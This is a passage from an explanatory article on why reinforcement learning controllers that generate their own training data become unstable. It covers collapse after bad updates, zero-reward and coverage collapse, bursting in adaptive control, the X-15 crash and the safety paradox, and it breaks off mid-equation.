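# Training instability when a learning controller generates its own data

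## How a controller learns from data it generates itself

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make high scores more common. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) credits these methods with world-class play in Go and chess. Practical problems proved harder, until several groups trained controllers in simulation and successfully transferred them to the real world.

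Most machine learning starts from an existing dataset. A reinforcement learning controller instead generates most of its own data, because it trains on a record of what it did earlier in training. This data can lead it to solutions that no human would have put in a dataset. But the quality of the data depends on the quality of the controller, so a change that makes the controller worse can also make its data worse. This is expensive on a robot, where collecting data uses power, requires supervision and sometimes breaks hardware.

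### One turn of the loop

Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control*, used a simple control task. Two identical tanks sit one above the other, each with a small hole in the bottom. A pump pushes water into the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, which drains into a container. Every two seconds the controller sets the pump's voltage between 0 and 10 volts. The goal is to keep the water in the lower tank at a set level, which changes every 400 seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose this task because reinforcement learning can struggle with it, even though conventional controllers handle it well.

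The controller reads the two water levels and the set level. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions (usually a neural network), outputs a voltage, with random noise added so that the learner tries different voltages. The pump runs for two seconds. The controller then reads the levels again and receives a reward, which in this task is minus the distance between the lower tank's level and the set level, so 1 cm off scores −1 and an exact match scores 0. The learner stores the old levels, voltage, reward and new levels as one step. Eventually an update changes the policy's parameters, and the changed policy outputs the next voltage.

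Control engineers call the system being controlled the "plant", and they minimise costs, whereas reinforcement learning maximises rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

Water takes time to run from one tank to the other, so a voltage that looks useless now may pay off a minute later. For this reason the learner maximises the return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

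$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Zhang and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps (200 seconds) away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Because the return arrives late and mixes the effects of many actions, many learners train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return to expect from a state or from an action in that state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual update. Suppose the critic's estimate for running the pump at 6 volts in some state is −20. The pump runs, the water ends up 1 cm from the set level, and the critic's estimate for what follows is −18. The new figure for 6 volts is −1 + 0.99 × (−18) = −18.82. The update moves the old estimate slightly towards this figure, most of which comes from the critic's own estimate of what follows.

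The policy's update uses the advantage, which is how much higher an action's value is than the policy's average value in the same state. If applying 6 volts has a value of −18.8 and the policy's average is −19.5, the advantage is +0.7 and the update makes 6 volts more likely. A negative advantage makes an action less likely.

All of this happens only in states that the controller actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the probability of being in each state at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has been in charge from the start. Averaging over $T$ steps gives the policy's state distribution:

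$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

This distribution describes how often the policy visits each situation when it runs. A good tank policy mostly visits situations near the set levels, while one that leaves the pump off mostly visits situations with empty tanks. When the system's dynamics are unknown, nobody can calculate the distribution in advance, and the only way to sample it is to run the policy.

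Algorithms also differ in how old their data may be. An on-policy learner uses only data from the current policy, or one very close to it. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Zhang and colleagues used on their tank, is on-policy. It collects a batch of data, updates the policy while limiting how far each update moves it, and then collects a new batch. An off-policy learner can also use data from other policies, including its own earlier ones or a human demonstrator. It typically keeps a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which it draws training samples. To train a simulated running robot, Vernade and colleagues kept the latest 100,000 steps and drew 256 of them at random for each update. The main advantage of reusing data is that the learner needs fewer steps on the real machine.

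### Why a fixed dataset is more forgiving

If a bad update halfway through training makes an image classifier label every photograph a cat, the photographs and their training labels stay the same, so the next pass over the data contains all the evidence it did before. The tank controller generates its own data, so if a bad update makes it switch the pump off and leave it off, the next thousand samples will mostly show empty tanks.

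The usual theory of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A controller breaks that assumption as soon as it acts, even if somebody else collected its training data. Jaeger and Geiger describe a network that learns to drive from expert drivers. The experts stay near the middle of the lane, so the data contains no examples of steering back to it. One small error puts the car in a position the network hasn't seen in training, where its next error is likely to be bigger.

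Ross and colleagues showed that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ expected mistakes over $T$ steps when it runs on its own. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. This is a worst case, and a system that recovers easily from mistakes will do much better. The standard remedy is to let the learner collect its own data, so that the dataset includes the states its mistakes lead to. The drawback is that the dataset then changes whenever the policy does.

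Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) came close to isolating the effect of that movement in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN, an off-policy algorithm, on a simplified version of the video game Breakout. In one condition the learner used a fixed buffer of data from another agent's training, and in another it filled the buffer itself. Both buffers held data from a changing series of policies, but the learner's behaviour altered the data only in the buffer it filled itself.

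The researchers tracked the sharpest curvature of the training loss, the error that the updates try to reduce. On the fixed buffer, the curvature rose to the threshold where gradient descent would diverge on a simple quadratic loss, then hovered there, much as it does in supervised learning. On the self-filled buffer, it levelled off below the threshold, although the loss still became more erratic. Another algorithm, C51, showed the opposite pattern, with curvature that usually stayed below the threshold on fixed data but rose far above it on self-generated data. The feedback therefore changes how training behaves, but these results don't show that it always makes training worse. Instability in the loss also did not reliably show up in the agent's reward.

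### When performance drops

Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, state the central problem. As long as the learner improves, it keeps supplying itself with useful data. If its performance drops, the data it generates may be too poor for a quick recovery. (Their own remedy is to go back to a saved earlier copy of the learner.)

The drop can start for ordinary reasons. Dasagi and colleagues mention errors in the learned networks, badly chosen settings and poor exploration. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar list for reinforcement learning with deep networks, including biased value estimates and the general unpredictability of such networks. Self-generated data need not trigger the drop, but it makes the drop persist.

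Something like this happened on the real water tank. After 5,000 samples, a little under three hours of pumping, Zhang and colleagues' PPO learner seems to have settled on full voltage at all times. The random noise on the voltage then barely changed the water level, so new samples contained almost no information about how to control it. Test runs of the policy after 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 samples looked identical in the plot.

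This evidence is only suggestive. The learner had never performed well, so its performance could not have collapsed. The comparison also stopped at 15,000 samples, whereas in simulation the same algorithm needed 20,000 to 25,000 just to match a roughly tuned conventional controller, so the learner might have improved in a longer run. But 10,000 samples without visible progress is roughly what one would expect from a learner whose data had stopped being informative.

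### Replay buffers hold self-generated data too

A replay buffer seems to protect against this instability because it keeps good data after the policy has gotten worse. According to *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best past policy in the buffer sets a theoretical lower bound on the performance a learner can get from that buffer.

But the buffer holds data from a changing mixture of the learner's own earlier policies. Suppose the tank controller records one step every two seconds, and its policy gets stuck at full voltage when the buffer is full at 100,000 steps. Ten hours later, 18% of the stored data comes from the stuck policy. After about 56 hours, data from the stuck policy has replaced all the good data.

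An algorithm may also fail to reach the floor while the good data is still available. Vernade and colleagues point out that the usual critic update can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that popular off-policy algorithms such as SAC and TD3 have no guarantee against this.

Dasagi and colleagues saw this problem when they ran DDPG, an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer, on simulated robots at twice the recommended learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Its performance dropped and took a long time to recover. In a separate test, they randomly set every training setting to between 50% and 150% of its normal value. DDPG again tended to be unstable, while TD3, also off-policy, held up better, so the choice of algorithm matters. A replay buffer delays the feedback between the learner and its data but doesn't remove it, because the learner still fills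 the buffer.

### Falling performance, diverging states and broken limits

Machine learning researchers and control engineers often mean different things by "instability". In machine learning, the word usually refers to performance that falls during training. Instability in this sense is a property of a series of policies, each slightly different from the one before. A large fall from which the learner recovers slowly or not at all is called a collapse.

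In control engineering, stability concerns how the physical system behaves under a controller. Vernade and colleagues define a target state as stable if the system stays close to it after starting nearby. The state diverges if it keeps moving away from the target or swings around it more and more widely.

Control engineers generally use "safety" to mean staying within stated limits. A constraint violation happens whenever the system crosses one of those limits, for example by colliding with something or spilling something.

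For example, a tank might have a set level of 5 cm and a rim at 10 cm. The old policy kept the water within 0.1 cm of the set level. After an update, the new policy holds it steady at 3 cm, and the reward per step falls from about −0.1 to −2. If the learner stays stuck there, this counts as a collapse, even though the water is steady and none has spilled.

Suppose that a policy early in training leaves the water 2 cm off target. An update makes the policy react far more strongly, and the level starts to swing above and below 5 cm. The swings double in size every 100 seconds, growing from 0.05 cm to 0.8 cm by the end of a 400-second run. The return has gone up and the water never came near the rim, but the system is unstable. If the run continued, the swings would keep growing until the pump hit its voltage limits.

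Finally, if the set level is moved to 9.8 cm, a well-trained policy fills the tank quickly, overshoots, spills water over the rim for a few seconds and then settles at the set level. This violates a constraint without any collapse or divergence. Overshooting may even bring a higher return. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, which ignored overflow, the controller that overshot slightly also received slightly more reward.

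A controller can violate its safety limits often but only by small amounts. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes simulations of gates that regulate the water level of a Danish fjord. In the most common scenario, the baseline controller, which did not use learning, let the water level stay outside its safety range more than a third of the time, but never by more than 2 cm.

Return can also fall for reasons unrelated to training. Vernade and colleagues trained a policy for their running robot, froze it, and then halved the damping in the robot's joints. Performance dropped drastically although the policy had not changed.

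People confuse these problems partly because they often all affect the same number, the return. *KCRL* (2022) observes that ordinary reinforcement learning has no explicit stability requirement and relies on instability usually lowering the reward. Designers can add penalties for instability or broken limits to the reward, but Vernade and colleagues warn that the controller may still become unstable or break limits while it learns. The method in *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) may try some unstable controllers during learning, although its final controller is stable with high probability. It therefore switches to a safe backup whenever the system leaves a predefined region. Anyone judging a training run needs the record of states and limit crossings as well as the returns.

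## How one bad update can cut off the data needed to recover

A collapse can begin with a single update that moves the policy too far. If the states and actions that the new policy tries rarely lead to good outcomes, later updates have little data for correcting the mistake.

### A pump with a dead zone

Suppose a pump delivers no water until its speed reaches a threshold $h$. Above $h$ it always delivers enough water, but higher speeds use more electricity. The reward is zero below $h$, and above $h$ it is the value of the water minus the cost of the electricity. The best speed is therefore just above $h$, very close to speeds that give zero reward.

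The policy draws each speed from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learner adjusts only the mean. With the mean at $h+0.5$, 84% of the speeds deliver water. The rewards for these speeds differ, so the learner can use them to tell which speeds are better.

Now suppose an update slows the pump too much, moving the mean to $h-1.5$. Only 0.13% of sampled speeds then deliver any water. A batch of 50 has a 6.5% chance of containing at least one such speed, so it takes about 15 batches on average to get one.

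The wait grows very quickly with the size of the overshoot. If the mean had landed at $h-2$, the wait would be about 630 batches. A more random policy recovers more easily. With a standard deviation of 1 and the mean at $h-1.5$, 97% of batches would contain at least one informative action. But that randomness makes a good policy perform worse, because more of its speeds fall below $h$.

### Why a batch of zero returns changes nothing

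REINFORCE is the simplest of the policy gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO. It runs the policy for an episode of $T$ steps and then estimates which way to move the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\hat{g} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $G_t$ is the return from that step onwards. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by the return gives an update that strongly raises the probability of actions with high returns and lowers the probability of actions with negative returns.

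For the pump, each episode is a single choice of speed, and the only parameter is the mean $\mu$. The gradient for a batch of 50 is then

$$\hat{g}(\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma^2}\, G_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Every speed below $h$ has $G_i = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum. If all 50 speeds are below $h$, the gradient is exactly zero and the mean doesn't move. The next batch comes from the same distribution, with the same 6.5% chance of containing anything useful.

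A sampled speed above $h$ pushes the mean strongly in the right direction because it is so far from the mean, but such samples are too rare to make up for the empty batches. If every delivery earned the same reward, the average gradient would be about 55 times smaller with the mean at $h-1.5$ than at $h+0.5$.

Changing the reward for failure from 0 to −1 wouldn't solve this. The updates would no longer be zero, but if every action in a batch earned the same return, they would cancel on average and leave only noise. The learner needs returns that differ between actions. The water-tank learner that seemed stuck at full voltage also had non-zero rewards, but they barely depended on the noise in its actions.

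### Zero collapse in a simulated auction

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) demonstrates this failure in a simulated advertising auction. In each episode, the learner bids in five auctions against a rival that always bids 5. It wins and pays its bid if it bids more than the rival, and loses and pays nothing if it bids less. The learner receives the value of its wins at the end of the episode. The highest possible return is 25, which requires winning every auction at barely more than 5, and a learner that loses all five gets zero. As with the pump, the best action is very close to actions that earn nothing.

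In the main experiments, every policy started with a mean bid of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Practically every early bid won, so the learner began with informative data and could lose it only later. In each epoch, the learner collected 50 new episodes and made one update. Kumar and colleagues ran every setting for 500 epochs with three random seeds. They compared REINFORCE with an actor-critic, which replaces the measured returns with a critic's estimates.

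| Algorithm | Learning rate | Outcome of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $10^{-7}$ | All improved briefly, then collapsed early |
| REINFORCE | $10^{-6}$ | Two collapsed early, one stayed at a low reward |
| REINFORCE | $10^{-5}$ | None reached an informative reward |
| Actor-critic | $10^{-9}$ | All improved slowly, without collapsing |
| Actor-critic | $10^{-8}$ | All improved substantially, then collapsed |
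| Actor-critic | $10^{-7}$ | All collapsed early |

The slowest actor-critic runs are weak evidence of stability because they hadn't yet reached the rewards at which the faster runs collapsed.

The most effective remedy was to limit the size of each update. Kumar and colleagues replaced the fixed learning rate with one that shrinks as the gradient $g_k$ grows:

$$\alpha_k = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\|g_k\|^2 + 10^{-12}}}$$

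This rule keeps the parameters from moving further than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in one update. All 18 REINFORCE runs that used it kept a high reward over 1,000 epochs, as did six of the nine actor-critic runs. Of the other three, two collapsed late and one stayed low. The threshold for a high reward is lenient, requiring only an average return of at least 5 over the last 100 epochs.

It also helped to replace ReLU in the output layer, which is flat for all negative inputs, with softplus, a smoother function with no flat part. With softplus, all three REINFORCE runs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ kept a high reward. Some of this benefit may come from slower learning, because softplus made the outputs respond less to each update. Actor-critic runs with softplus lasted 1,000 epochs without collapsing at $10^{-7}$, but all three collapsed at $10^{-6}$.

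Two other remedies did less:

- **A baseline**, which is a learned estimate of the expected return that the algorithm subtracts from each actual return. It didn't change any of the REINFORCE outcomes in the table. It did steady REINFORCE in combination with softplus at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but not at $10^{-4}$. A baseline gives losing bids a negative weight while some bids still win. Once no bids win, it provides no consistent direction back.
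- **A better starting point.** Without the high opening bids, most runs earned zero from beginning to end. High opening bids fixed that but didn't prevent later collapses.

Combining softplus with the limit on update size kept 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs at a high reward. The actor-critic still collapsed in all three runs at the loosest limit and in two of three at the middle one. Near one actor-critic collapse, the critic rated losing bids above winning ones. Limiting the size of an update does not correct its direction when the critic's ratings are wrong in this way.

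### Good actions can become rare without an overshoot

Even a small, accurate update can make a policy collect less data on the best action. Suppose a policy chooses among three pump settings: the best one (reward 1) 10% of the time, a decent one (reward 0.9) 80% of the time, and a useless one (reward 0) 10% of the time. One exact gradient step of size 1, with a separate parameter for each setting, raises the expected reward from 0.82 to 0.83 but lowers the probability of the best setting from 10% to 9.7%. The decent setting gains most because the policy already picks it so often.

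In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure how many tries a policy needs, on average, to produce an optimal response. They call growth in this number coverage collapse. In their example, the starting policy needs at most six tries. They prove that REINFORCE then increases the number exponentially while the expected reward keeps rising, and that it needs exponentially many steps to recover. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the collapse. Penalizing the KL divergence from the starting policy doesn't prevent it either. This divergence measures how different the two policies' action probabilities are. The penalty has to be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty takes effect only after coverage has collapsed.

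This is a worst case, constructed for a single-step problem with language models in mind. It shows that a policy's return can rise even when the policy tries the best actions too rarely to learn from them. It doesn't establish how often this happens in robots or pumps.

### From the auction to physical control

Kumar and colleagues leave open whether zero collapse occurs in other environments. Their networks were tiny, with four hidden layers of four units each, and they ran only three seeds per setting. The auction's reward also has an unusually sharp edge next to a completely flat region, while many controllers have smoother rewards. The tank controller's reward, for example, gets steadily worse as the water moves away from the set level, so a policy that has drifted usually still gets useful data. The auction is more like a controller with a dead zone or a pass-or-fail reward, such as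 a gripper that either lifts an object or doesn't.

Sharp drops in reward occur in standard benchmarks. *Cliff Diving* (2022) moved trained policies step by step along their gradient directions. In some tasks, including the Atari game Pong, the reward rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the study concludes that these drops affect policy gradient training.

There is also evidence that robot policies learn poorly when they start with a low success rate. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to objects and grasp them. Reinforcement learning raised one policy's success rate in simulation from 67% to 83%. With the same settings, a policy that started at 40% stayed near that level and peaked at 42%. The algorithm compares attempts in groups and discards any group in which every attempt fails, so a weak policy loses much of its data.

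That may not fully explain the result. If attempts succeeded independently 40% of the time, all eight attempts in a group would fail less than 2% of the time. The explanation is more plausible if the failures were concentrated in certain difficult situations.

*Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) found that DPPO, a method for improving robot policies after they learn from demonstrations, often failed when the starting policy rarely succeeded (about 10% of the time on one task). A newer algorithm, FPO++, worked better with weak starting policies, so a low success rate doesn't prevent every method from learning, but a rate of zero may. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a language-model task that the model never solved at the start, and none of them learned. All of them succeeded on a version that the model solved about 20% of the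 time.

Those policies were weak from the start, so they don't show a collapse, in which a good policy becomes weak. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) reports this kind of collapse in a 450-million-parameter policy for a simulated robot. Continued PPO updates often destroyed the policy's ability to do individual tasks while its average performance across all tasks still looked healthy.

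Low-precision arithmetic may have limited how much the policy changed, since it left 96% of the parameters that control the robot's actions unchanged over three consecutive rounds of training. When the researchers stored the parameters at higher precision so that small changes could accumulate, the policy collapsed both with and without their remedy, though they tried this with only one seed. The study doesn't establish that a loss of informative data caused any of these failures, but it is a good reason to track each task separately.

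### How widely returns vary after one update

Even at an ordinary learning rate, the effect of an update can depend on which samples are in the batch. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured this on simulated walking robots in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They took 600 policies from various stages of training with PPO, TD3 and SAC. They made 1,000 updated copies of each policy, each with a single update on a different batch, and ran every copy for 1,000 steps. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic, and every run started from the same state, so only the updates could cause differences in return between copies of the same policy.

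They counted an update as a failure if the return $Y$ fell below half of the most common return, and they called the share of failures the left-tail probability:

$$\text{LTP}(Y) = P\left[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(Y)\right]$$

For many policies, a single update caused a failure up to roughly 10% of the time. Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how often this happened. One hopping robot had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to falling, while another with a similar return hopped upright and was barely affected by updates.

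A failing policy typically collected rewards at the same rate as a successful one until it made a misstep. The walking robot then fell, which ended the episode. The running robot, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a state with little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

Most failures of this kind can't lead to a collapse. A TD3 run makes hundreds of thousands of policy updates, so if even a small share did lasting damage, hardly any run would succeed. A failed policy is also only one small step from a good one, and a learner with a replay buffer still has the good policy's data. Rahn and colleagues didn't continue training from the failed policies, so their figures measure how often updates are bad but don't measure how often the learner recovers.

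They also tested a way to reject bad updates. For each proposed update, the procedure works as follows:

1. It makes many further trial updates from the current policy and from the proposed one.
2. It runs all the resulting policies and records their returns.
3. For each of the two starting points, it averages the worst returns, for example the lowest 10%. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
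4. It accepts the proposed update only if the new CVaR is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the old one, where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. Otherwise it restores the previous networks and replay buffer.

The left-tail probability would be a poor criterion here, because a policy that always performs badly has no sudden failures to count. After only 40 gradient steps, the procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did. But the procedure is hardly practical outside a fast simulator, because every update needs many trial runs and some will end in a fall.

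*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) gives PPO a critic that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. The method lowers the advantage estimate when this distribution is lopsided (high skewness) or has many extreme values (high kurtosis). This is meant to steer the policy away from situations with erratic outcomes, using less computation than testing every update.

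The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one update, averaged over ten seeds. Lower values mean steadier returns. The second column shows how closely the critic's values tracked the actual returns under ordinary PPO.

| Task | Correlation of critic and return | PPO | Rahn and colleagues' test | Skewness penalty | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 98 | 77 |
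| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 288 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 142 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 227 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D, with comparable returns. On HalfCheetah, it made the spread 56% wider than with plain PPO, and Rahn and colleagues' test also did worse than plain PPO. Jabs and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah's critic was already tracking the returns well, so there was little to correct. That fits the table, but only one of the four tasks had a high correlation, so the explanation needs testing on more tasks. Until then, anyone who uses the penalty should measure the spread on their own system.

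### Returns also swing when the data stays fixed

The learner's changing data may not cause all of this instability. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, removed that factor by training networks to imitate an expert controller from a fixed set of recordings, a method known as behaviour cloning.

To make the problem as easy as they could, the researchers used a deterministic simulator and expert, and gave the imitator 900 recordings of 1,000 steps each and a network large enough to copy the expert exactly. Even so, on a simulated two-legged walker, the return could change by more than 50% of its maximum between one update and the next, while the imitation error varied by less than 1% of its range. The swings continued even when the researchers supplied fresh expert recordings at every step, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause.

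Rahn and colleagues found something similar when they trained clones of their TD3 policies. On average, the clones were about as likely to fail after a single update as the originals.

The policy's actions still affect the states it meets later in an episode, and small differences can grow over the episode. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, describe this growth with the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If two runs start a tiny distance apart, the distance after $t$ steps is roughly $e^{\lambda t}$ times as large. When $\lambda > -\log\gamma$, the differences can grow faster than the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks them, and the return may be so jagged as a function of the policy's parameters that it has no gradient. With $\gamma = 0.99$, growth of just over 1% per step meets this condition.

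The experiments broadly agree with the theory. The return of a simple pendulum controller changed smoothly with its parameters. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, and for a hopping robot, the return became more jagged as $\gamma$ rose towards 0.99. But the theory assumes an infinitely long task. With a fixed number of steps and smooth dynamics, the gradient always exists, though it can be extremely steep.

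Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. Larger networks, different architectures and standard regularisation didn't stop the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped, but made training slower or more expensive. The best remedy was weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the parameters as a running average:

$$\tilde{\theta}^{(t+1)} = (1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde{\theta}^{(t)} + \gamma_t\,\theta^{(t+1)}$$

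Here $\gamma_t$ is a small averaging weight, unrelated to the discount factor. Training continues on $\theta$ as usual, and the averaged copy $\tilde{\theta}$ is the one to deploy. Averaging reduced the swings in every setup tested and never hurt performance. Some robots, including the four-legged ant, benefited less because their swings were small to begin with.

A simple model explains why averaging the parameters works. Suppose the return is good only within a small distance of the ideal parameters and falls sharply beyond it. Noisy updates move the parameters around the ideal point, often too far in one direction or another. Their average is close to the ideal point, so it can be a good policy even when most of the individual policies are bad.

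The same model suggests why averaging may not rescue a learner that collects its own data. If the parameters go over the edge and stay there, as in the auction, the average eventually goes over too. The averaged copy also can improve the data only if it controls the system during training. Block and colleagues note that the swings they studied seem less pronounced when a learner gathers data online. In a small, informal test, even recording the expert's corrections from slightly disturbed states reduced the swings significantly.

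## How good control can leave the learner short of information

Good performance, like bad performance, can leave a learner without the data it needs to correct its errors. Once a controller holds its system steady, each sample looks much like the last, and the data no longer includes the situations that would reveal a wrong estimate. Control engineers were already studying this problem in the 1980s.

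### One equation for two unknowns

In adaptive control, a controller estimates the parameters of a system while running it, and recalculates its feedback rule from the latest estimates. Take a very simple system:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t)$$

$x$ is the distance from the target, $u$ is the controller's action, and $b$ is the strength of that action. Suppose the true values, which the controller doesn't know, are $a=1.2$ and $b=1$, so without control any deviation grows by 20% per step. The current rule, $u=-x$, gives $x(t+1) = (a-b)\,x(t) = 0.2\,x(t)$. This is good control because it removes 80% of any deviation at every step.

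But the data determine only the difference, $a-b=0.2$. The estimates $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$ fit the data exactly as well as the true values do. A longer recording doesn't help, because the action is always minus the state. Random disturbances don't help either, because $u$ still equals $-x$ when they change $x$.

The missing property is persistent excitation. Write $\phi(t)$ for the column vector containing $x(t)$ and $u(t)$. The data is persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and a number $\alpha>0$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

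$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} \phi(k)\,\phi(k)^\top \succeq \alpha I$$

The condition requires every window of $N$ steps to contain enough variation to reveal any combination of errors in the two estimates. Under the rule $u=-x$, no positive $\alpha$ works, because raising both estimates by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The condition covers every window because many adaptive controllers gradually discard old data to follow changes in the system, so they need new informative data to replace it.

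### How a burst starts and ends

Suppose small measurement errors slowly shift the estimates to $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, and nothing in the data corrects them. The controller then looks for a better rule of the form $u=-kx$. Its model predicts that each step will multiply the deviation by $0.3-0.1k$, so $k=3$ should remove it in a single step.

On the true system, $u=-3x$ multiplies the deviation by $1.2-3=-1.8$ at each step, so the state swings from one side of the target to the other, and each swing is 80% larger than the last. A deviation of 0.01 grows past 1 after eight steps.

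The swing also supplies the missing equation, since the data under the new rule gives $a-3b=-1.8$. Subtracting this from $a-b=0.2$ gives $2b=2$, so $b=1$ and $a=1.2$. The controller switches to $u=-1.2x$, which removes the deviation in one step. The system settles, the data again contains only one equation, and the estimates can drift again.

Engineers call this pattern bursting. Long quiet periods are broken by short, violent swings that correct the estimates. In the example, one bad step is enough to correct them. A controller that averages over noisy samples takes longer, and over ten steps the deviation would grow about 357-fold.

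*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) showed that several widely used estimation algorithms can burst, and suggested ways to avoid it. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) derived a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of such algorithms when excitation is insufficient and something perturbs the system. Switching to another algorithm in that class therefore can't fully solve the problem.

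The direct remedy is to add a small random probing signal $d$ to the action, so that $u=-x+d$. The action then no longer mirrors the state, so $a$ and $b$ can be estimated separately from the data. The probe also makes control worse. If it is as large as the random disturbances already acting on the system, it doubles the variance of the state, and estimating $b$ with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 steps. A probe 30% as large adds only 9% to the variance but takes about 1,100 steps to reach the same accuracy.

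The random noise that most reinforcement learning policies add to their actions also helps the learner see how the system responds to different actions. The learner can again run short of information if the noise shrinks as the policy improves, or if someone switches it off on the deployed machine while learning continues.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. The third X-15 had an adaptive flight controller, the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the plane broke up during re-entry, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal flight accident involving a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

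The MH-96 flight controller adjusted its gain, which is how strongly it reacted to an error. In thin air the control surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high. At lower altitudes, the same gain shakes the aircraft. According to Thompson and Welsh in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, the controller found the right level by raising the gain until the loop that drives the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then raising or lowering the gain based on the size of the oscillation.

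The accident board found several causes, which NASA's *Michael J. Adams* summarises. Adams let the aircraft turn far off its heading because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. An electrical disturbance early in the flight had also degraded the controls and added to his workload. The aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound, but came out of it high enough for Adams to have a good chance of landing. The MH-96 controller then began to oscillate, which kept its gain from falling as the air grew denser. The board concluded that the controller caused the breakup.

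In a later review, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr also blame the breakup on the controller's oscillations but put more weight on earlier events. The electrical disturbance came from an experiment that nobody had tested properly before installing it on the aircraft. Ground control had clear signs of malfunction but didn't abort the flight. The reviewers found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

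None of these accounts lists missing excitation as a cause. The MH-96 produced its own test oscillation, and the aircraft was moving violently when control failed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) attributes the final loss of control to saturation. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when controlling one took everything the surfaces could deliver, nothing was left for the other. In two less serious incidents, the controller did lose information, but because of too much motion rather than too little. Large signals saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation that the controller was trying to measure, so it raised the gain when the gain was already too high.

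Something closer to bursting did happen during the system's development. When there was little motion, the gain drifted too high, and the controls shook briefly once the motion exceeded the slack in the mechanical linkage. NASA's engineers largely eliminated the shaking by limiting the speed of the actuators and making the gain fall faster.

### Safer policies see fewer failures

Reinforcement learning has an equivalent problem with safety limits. Suppose the tank controller learns to keep the water below the rim. It then collects almost no data on overflows, so its estimate of how high the water can safely rise is based on fewer and fewer examples. If that estimate becomes too optimistic, the tank overflows again.

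Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Each success leaves the controller with less of the kind of data it learned from. The paper contrasts this with sparse rewards, where each success makes the next one easier to learn.

Their analysis concerns the feasibility function, a learned estimate of whether the policy can stay within its limits indefinitely from a given state. The version they use is

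$$F^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

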